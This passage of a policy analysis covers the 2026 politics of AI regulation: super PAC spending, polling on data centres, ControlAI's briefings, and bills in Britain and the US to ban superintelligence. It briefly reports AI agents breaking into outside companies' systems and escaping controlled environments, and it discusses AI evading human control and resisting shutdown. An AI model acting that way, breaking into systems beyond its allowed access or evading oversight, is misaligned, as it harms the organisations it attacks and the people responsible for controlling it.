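Money has more scope to influence primaries, because in a safe district the primary in effect chooses the member of Congress, and voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. By early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries and only Jesse Jackson Jr. had lost, despite $1.4 million in support. But many of the candidates were favourites in their primaries too. Flint already had Trump's endorsement when the fund spent $877,000 on advertisements for him, and he beat Al Olszewski by 30 points. "I got crushed,"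 Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times, and said a grassroots candidate couldn't compete with that kind of money. The money probably doesn't account for a gap that large, but his explanation could still frighten other candidates if they believe it.

### Electricity bills, jobs and extinction

Voters had turned against the industry by November. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress, another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, and 76 per cent would oppose one in their community. They also report that voters went against the industry on all but one of 41 local ballot measures on restricting data centres, though other trackers give slightly different totals.

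These answers don't mean that data centres decided 56 per cent of votes, because someone who was already going to vote Democratic can truthfully say that data centres were a factor, and asking the question that way invites people to say yes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) says that data centres were not the most important issue. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted Republican. In a pre-election poll in Wisconsin, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

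Interested parties disagree about what the vote meant. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, calls talk of an AI election "wish-casting" and says voters were judging Trump and his economy. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an AI safety group, thinks data centres stood for people's fears of being replaced by AI, losing their livelihoods and paying more for energy. He also mentioned corruption by technology "oligarchs". He didn't list loss of control among the fears, even though he has an incentive to connect the vote to the dangers he campaigns about.

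None of these polls reported a question about human extinction. Some of the people who expect AI to do more harm than good may have had extinction in mind, but others may have been worried about jobs or children's use of chatbots. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a prominent winner, did mention extinction in his victory speech, saying that technology leaders were building bunkers while warning that their AI "risks human extinction".

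The distinction affects what legislators are likely to do. They can please voters worried about electricity bills by making data centres pay for their own power, but this does not limit how capable the next model is. A pause in construction might slow AI development somewhat, but analysts quoted by The Free Press Journal expect some projects to move to other states. The public now distrusts the companies, but safety advocates still have to persuade voters and legislators that the risk of losing control of AI is a reason to act.

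### Whether the threat changed anyone's position

There is no good public evidence that any member of Congress changed position or stayed silent because of Leading the Future. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says the fund tried to "intimidate" legislators out of taking political risks. She may be right about its aim, but she doesn't name anyone who backed down.

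Transformer reported in December 2025 that Hochul was considering a weaker RAISE Act shortly after the advertisements against its author began. The timing looks suggestive, but the fund had reported spending only $118,350 on the advertisements at that point, they targeted a race she was not in, and she had a separate reason to weaken the bill, which was to copy California. The best-documented pressure on a legislator came from the White House, which pressed Doug Fiefia to drop his AI bill in Utah. Axios reports that he stayed publicly defiant, criticised AI super PACs in his campaign and won election to the state Senate.

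Politicians who received the money didn't always take the positions their donors wanted. Donalds supported state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the fund's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, took a position closer to the fund's, but this isn't evidence that it changed his mind, because the fund looks for candidates who agree with it. Both networks courted Gottheimer, and Leading the Future endorsed him.

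Silence is harder to study because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record, but primary filing deadlines could help. Once the deadline has passed, a member in a safe seat with no primary challenger has little to fear from the fund until the next election. If the threat had kept members quiet, those without a challenger should then have increased their sponsorship of AI safety bills relative to members with one. Because deadlines vary by state, comparing states would help separate this effect from that of the news. Researchers could also ask members' staff, in confidence, whether the fund came up when their office decided not to sponsor a bill.

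By September, even a critic of the fund, Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action, thought the threat was fading. He told The New Republic (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*) that the fund had set out to "scare people into line" but was now on the defensive. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members to fear angry voters more than hostile advertising. But the network still had $34 million in October and says it will spend again in 2028, when voters may be thinking less about AI.

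The fund can also stop a bill that most of Congress wants if its support helps to keep 41 senators opposed. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. The fund has concentrated its Senate money on Republicans in safe states, and campaign donors tend to get meetings with more senior people, as the CREDO experiment found.

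## From lawmakers' support to bills on superintelligence

Most of the British parliamentarians who support ControlAI's campaign have only signed its statement. In 2026 a smaller group held debates, tabled an amendment and introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. In September two members of the US Congress also introduced a bill to ban it. Neither the British nor the US government supported a ban. By September AI agents had also broken into outside companies' systems, which makes it harder to tell how much ControlAI's briefings had achieved.

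### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, asked how ministers would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He quoted the head of MI5, who had warned that autonomous AI systems might evade human control. On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked whether ministers planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. In both debates, peers spoke for a few minutes each, a minister replied, and there was no vote.

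ControlAI's influence on the first debate is clear from Hansard, republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its help with his speech, and Baroness Ritchie cited "helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers". Baroness Foster said that AI is grown, not built, and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's guess about how little researchers understand it, as ControlAI's advisers do in their briefings. Fairfax also asked the government to do what ControlAI wants, which is to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban.

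When legislators thank a group and repeat its arguments, the group has almost certainly influenced what they said, though it may not have changed their minds. Fairfax had first raised the subject in the Lords in his twenties, and Lord Clement-Jones, who made similar points, had co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI for nine years. The briefings seem to have given material and a specific request to peers who were already interested, which fits Hall and Deardorff's subsidy account better than the persuasion account.

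Even peers who took the danger seriously disagreed about what to do. Ten peers spoke before the minister did on 29 January, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, and about half supported a moratorium or a ban. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term. Lord Tarassenko had talked to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce one. Lord Stevenson hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

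Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the most detailed case against a moratorium. He said North Korea got nuclear weapons even though they require huge, visible facilities. He thought superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would help whichever rogue state or terrorist group ignored it. Three weeks earlier, Goldsmith had offered a partial answer, saying that governments have something to monitor because the most advanced AI depends on massive data centres and on chips that only a few machines can make. That seems right for today's largest models, but Markham's argument will get stronger if training a powerful model becomes much cheaper.

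Supporters replied with precedents. Hunt pointed to Cold War nuclear agreements and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which he said every country had signed within two years. In fact, not every country had ratified it until 2009, so the protocol shows that a global ban can work but not that one can be achieved quickly.

### How ministers answered

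Lord Leong, replying for the government on 8 January, said that some experts thought human-level AI could arrive by 2030, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. The government was also investing up to £15 million in research on keeping AI under control. But he argued that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, because a bank and a hospital use it differently and already have rules to follow.

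Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave the developers of general-purpose AI "a free pass". Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and that the government was still working out which to regulate. He thought it would be very difficult for one bill to cover everything. This is a reasonable objection to a single law for all uses of AI, but it doesn't address Clement-Jones's concern about developers, because a rule on how a hospital uses a chatbot can't prevent a developer from losing control of a model before anyone uses it.

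Baroness Lloyd of Effra did not mention a moratorium in her reply to Hunt's debate. She said she couldn't speculate about future legislation. She argued that Britain would be safest if it led in developing and using AI, because a country's security depends partly on who builds the models and owns the infrastructure. *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (Hersey, 2026) interprets this as the government's way of dismissing Hunt's proposal.

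Ministers gave much the same answers from February to July. On 3 February, in reply to Baroness Berger, Leong said the government would legislate where necessary but "carefully", without stifling innovation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026). In May an MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough when scientists were comparing the risk to nuclear weapons. According to Westminster Brief, the minister referred to existing rules on the use of AI and new powers over chatbots. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that another minister promised a "regulation for growth" bill in July. By then Labour had been in office for two years and still hadn't introduced the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful AI.

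### From an amendment to a bill

Backbenchers can try to get around such answers by amending a bill that the government already wants to pass. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, did this in March with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. His amendment would let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down as a last resort in an AI emergency. It would also define superintelligence in British law as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that ControlAI worked on the proposal with Sobel and that more than 10 MPs from several parties supported it.

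About 46 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement by early May, so if "more than 10" means 11 or 12, only about a quarter as many supported the amendment. Some of the others may not have heard about it, but the gap also suggests that the number of signatures overstates how many MPs will back a specific change in the law. Members of the House of Lords, including Clement-Jones, later proposed AI amendments too.

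ControlAI was also writing a complete bill, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. A draft appears to have been online by late May, with a note on ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page that supportive lawmakers would introduce it soon. Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the ten-minute rule, which lets a backbencher speak briefly for a new law. UK Parliament (2026) listed his motion after ministerial statements on Israel and Palestine and on online safety.

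Within two years of first emailing Parliament, the advocacy group ControlAI had written a bill and found an MP to introduce it. Agreeing to introduce a bill is a much stronger response than giving a signature. Developers also try to shape legislation when they suggest the wording of a clause, but ControlAI published its text and its role.

### What the bill would ban

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can defeat, displace or get around the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. It doesn't define superintelligence by comparing it with human intelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from the bill that Sobel introduced.

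This avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but nobody can safely test whether a finished system could overpower the state. The draft therefore restricts three kinds of "precursor" as well:

- **Resources**, starting with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses their AI chips, how much and for what purpose, and report suspected offences.
- **Skills**, namely hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, all without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, such as filtering the data they train on.
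- **Accelerants**, starting with AI systems that carry out AI research with little human approval. Intentionally pursuing this would be a crime.

A person who intentionally or recklessly worked towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. A court would normally have to order the model destroyed. Inspectors could enter laboratories and test systems. The home secretary could halt an activity for up to six months at a time if an AI system's dangerous skills posed a material threat to national security, even if the developer had broken no rule.

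The draft would cover a lot of ordinary AI development. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, so a developer would have to hold back a skill that customers want or find a way to separate the two. A security firm that trained an AI agent to break into its clients' networks to find their weak points might commit the main offence, because under the draft, intending to produce a benefit is no defence. The draft requires the precautions to be proportionate to the risk, but ministers would have to work out what that means.

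The bill also contains at least one plain mistake. The section on fines for ignoring the precautions cites the clause on the minister's duty to review them instead of the one that creates the offence. Government drafters would fix such an error quickly, but a private member's bill doesn't usually get that attention.

The ban would apply only to work carried out at least partly in Britain. Google DeepMind in London would have to comply, while OpenAI could continue its work in California. To address this, the draft would require the government to seek a worldwide treaty and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. The government would also have to plan for the possibility that someone builds superintelligence anyway, and rehearse the plan twice a year.

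### The letter, the refusal and the prime minister's shift

The government refused to back the ban on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government was nevertheless "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. The letter from more than 70 MPs and peers followed on 11 September. Stan reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and ranged from Labour's John McDonnell to the Conservative Goldsmith. They also asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek an international agreement.

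The letter is stronger evidence of commitment than the campaign statement because it asks for a ban. If it had about 70 signatories, up to about three-quarters of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters in May could have signed it. That would be a high share for a much more demanding request. But many of them had seen a summer of alarming AI news by then, so the briefings may not fully explain their support.

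Parliament listed the bill for second reading on Friday 13 November, but it is unclear whether MPs reached it that day. Ten-minute-rule bills usually wait behind other private members' bills on Fridays, and once time for debate has run out, a single MP can stop a bill from going further by calling out "object". MLex wrote in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) that MPs often use bills the government doesn't back to raise awareness of an issue. Sobel seemed to have a similar aim, since he wrote that his bill would compel the government to reckon with the threat.

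Burnham's position changed that autumn. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement, which he called a "tipping point". He called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", based on the principle that humans must always remain in control of AI. Under it, developers would be open about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage the risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

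The proposals include an attempt to reach an agreement through the G20, which the letter had asked for, but no ban on superintelligence. The G20 leaders' summit in Manchester isn't until late November 2027. A prime minister who was worried about AI and about to chair the G20 could easily have thought of seeking an agreement there without the letter.

### The American ban and the bills that followed

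In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 and 24 September. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had enough staff and had written safety rules. The Standard reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure the department would adjust every year.

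The European Union's AI Act uses the same figure to decide which models need extra testing, while the American bill would use it to decide which systems the pause covers. Developers couldn't train, modify or fine-tune those systems during the pause, or deploy any they hadn't yet released. Unless the bill makes an exception, the pause would also stop a company from retraining a model to make it safer.

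| | Sobel's bill (ControlAI's draft) | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state | AI that surpasses humans in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Limits on less advanced AI | Bans automated AI research and restricts dangerous skills | Pauses work above 10²⁵ operations until rules are ready |
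| Enforcement | Home secretary | New federal department |
| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for a company | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | "Corporate death penalty" |
| Other countries | Ministers must seek a treaty | Agreements, work with allies, and export controls |

The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders' office uses the phrase "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company. The 20-year sentence is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown.

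The bill has little chance of passing soon. It went to committees that Republicans controlled, and it will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat and one of the original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of her party's agenda from the first day of the new Congress. Her colleagues are divided over going that far, and Trump could veto a ban even if it won 60 votes in the Senate.

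Other members want the government to inspect AI and block dangerous systems without banning a whole category. House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, though joining it doesn't commit anyone to a bill. In early December, two proposals followed Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

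Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI improves and require meaningful human oversight of its development, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Sobel's bill would also ban such research, so the SAFE AI Act shares one of ControlAI's main aims without banning superintelligence by name. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

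### Voluntary measures in Washington

The Trump administration has preferred agreements with companies. In June it set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September Trump signed the White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, as well as an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

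Voluntary agreements have a clear advantage in speed. By early December the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, while Congress was still discussing drafts. Companies that depend on federal contracts may also find such requests hard to refuse. Hashim and colleagues say the licensing in Schiff's bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so the current "voluntary" approach may be stricter in practice than on paper.

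But this kind of agreement is weakest when it matters most, because a company can ignore an auditor who finds a serious danger in a model that is about to earn billions of dollars, and the accord contains no legal penalty for doing so. The public also can't easily tell which companies are keeping their promises. A law could solve both problems, which is one reason to keep working on a bill while the accord is in force.

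### Before and after the summer incidents

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that some of its models had got into the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq, Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner over internet access, not to a deliberate escape. The year's political events can be divided into those before these incidents and those after.

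| Date | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| January–February | Two Lords debates and several questions on superintelligence | |
| March | Sobel's shutdown amendment | |
| April | | Sanders's public panel on AI risk |
| May–June | ControlAI's draft bill; a Lords debate on a general AI bill | Voluntary process for sharing models |
| **July** | **AI agents break into outside systems**; Burnham takes office | **AI agents break into outside systems** |
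| September | Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham | House members' letter on agents; Sanders–Casar bill; White House accord |
| November | Burnham's call for an international agreement | Democrats win Congress; revised FRONTIER Act |
| December | | SAFE and MONITOR bills; deadline for hiring auditors |

British legislators had debated a moratorium and proposed emergency powers before the July incidents, and ControlAI had drafted its bill, so the incidents can't have caused any of this. ControlAI's briefings probably caused much of it, because several legislators publicly thanked ControlAI, which also helped write the amendment and the bill. A former defence secretary also called for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, which seems to date from June.

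But even in January, British legislators were responding to events and warnings as well as briefings. Fairfax based his question on the MI5 warning. Hunt quoted an essay that Amodei had published that week, and Foster described a cyberattack in which Chinese state-backed hackers had used Anthropic's AI for most of the work. A good briefing draws on the same events and warnings, so a legislator may not know whether the briefing, an event or a warning was decisive.

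Congress did much less about superintelligence before July. Sanders was already worried in April, and ControlAI had been briefing offices since 2025, but the bill to ban superintelligence came only after the incidents. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI bills, and ExecutiveGov reports that they cited AI agents escaping from controlled environments. When legislators cite an event as their reason and act within weeks of it, the event is more likely to have prompted them than a briefing the year before.

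### How much the briefings contributed

The briefings seem to have mainly influenced the content of the British proposals. Sobel could introduce a bill in September because ControlAI had already written one, and given the draft's date, he would probably have introduced it even without the summer's incidents. This case fits well with Jason Green-Lowe's argument that advocates should have a plan ready before a crisis. The incidents may have made more of Sobel's colleagues willing to sign the letter, but the government still didn't adopt the plan.

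Incidents explain more of what governments did, because ministers have to respond to an attack on a government department but can put off responding to a forecast of extinction. Burnham's warning on 30 November followed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government believes AI tools made possible. He also said that Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

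Public opinion explains the timing less well, because polls showed strong support for regulating AI long before governments did much. It may explain why the pressure has lasted. After the November elections, members of both American parties began arguing that they had to address voters' worries about AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, for instance, told his fellow Republicans to offer safeguards that would still let the country move fast.

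Apart from the attacks, developers' warnings probably influenced Burnham most. Two days before he spoke to the committee, he asked Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind how worried they were and what governments should do. He had also heard from the AI Security Institute, which said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Advocates, by contrast, had needed a letter from more than 70 parliamentarians to put their case to him, and his government had refused their main request within days. Developers didn't necessarily get what they wanted either.

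These causes also strengthened one another. The companies' earlier warnings gave ControlAI's advisers their most persuasive evidence, and the incidents made those warnings easier to believe. Dividing the credit into percentages would therefore be a mistake. The record supports the narrower claim that briefings helped put specific proposals before the British Parliament months before most governments were paying attention.

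### Why governments have not followed their backbenchers

Ministers control most of the timetable in the House of Commons, so a few dozen MPs can raise a subject but can't make the House vote on it. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that private members' bills very rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. In Congress, the majority's leaders and committee chairs have similar control. To get a vote, ControlAI would need to persuade the ministers and chairs, or win over so many members that refusing a vote would cause more trouble than allowing it.

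The government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, which gives ministers a reason not to support a ban that threatens those companies' executives with life imprisonment. Lloyd told the Lords that the government was putting over £500 million into British AI companies and had announced five "AI growth zones" for data centres. Hunt had opened the same debate by congratulating her department on a new fellowship scheme for public services, backed by $1 million from Meta.

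That doesn't make its argument insincere. If Britain banned advanced AI alone, developers could move the work abroad. The world would then face much the same danger, and Britain would have less expertise and less influence over how companies build AI. The AI Security Institute works closely with the companies to test their models, and ministers may fear losing access. Advocates can reply that the bill also requires the government to seek a treaty, but ministers would have to accept the losses at home immediately, with no guarantee that other countries would sign.

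Britain's dependence on the United States makes this harder. Leong told the Lords that American companies provide most of the best models, and that Britain had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to secure access to them. Neville-Jones expected the Trump administration to resist regulation at home and obstruct other countries that tried it. Hunt replied that rivals had signed arms agreements in worse times, and that no country would benefit from losing control of its own military systems. Burnham's compact partly follows Hunt's reasoning, but Britain can't make it work without the United States.

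Ministers have also doubted whether anyone can define superintelligence well enough to ban it. In January, according to Westminster Brief, the government told the Lords that experts still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could build it. A month earlier the AI minister Kanishka Narayan had written that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the possibility must be taken seriously, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Tarassenko gave the Lords an example of the problem of defining it. Google DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold, which nobody wants to ban, is already superhuman within its narrow field by one of the company's own definitions.

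The bills deal with this by defining superintelligence according to the harm it could do, or by restricting earlier, measurable steps. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, suggested another approach in the January debates, based on Mary Warnock's committee on human fertilisation. In 1984 the committee recommended that scientists stop experimenting on embryos after 14 days, although at the time they could keep embryos alive for only a couple of days. It chose a limit that inspectors could check, without having to settle when a human life begins, and the rule has lasted for 40 years. A similar commission on AI could decide which experiments developers must not carry out, such as letting AI systems redesign themselves without human approval, before anyone agrees on what superintelligence is.
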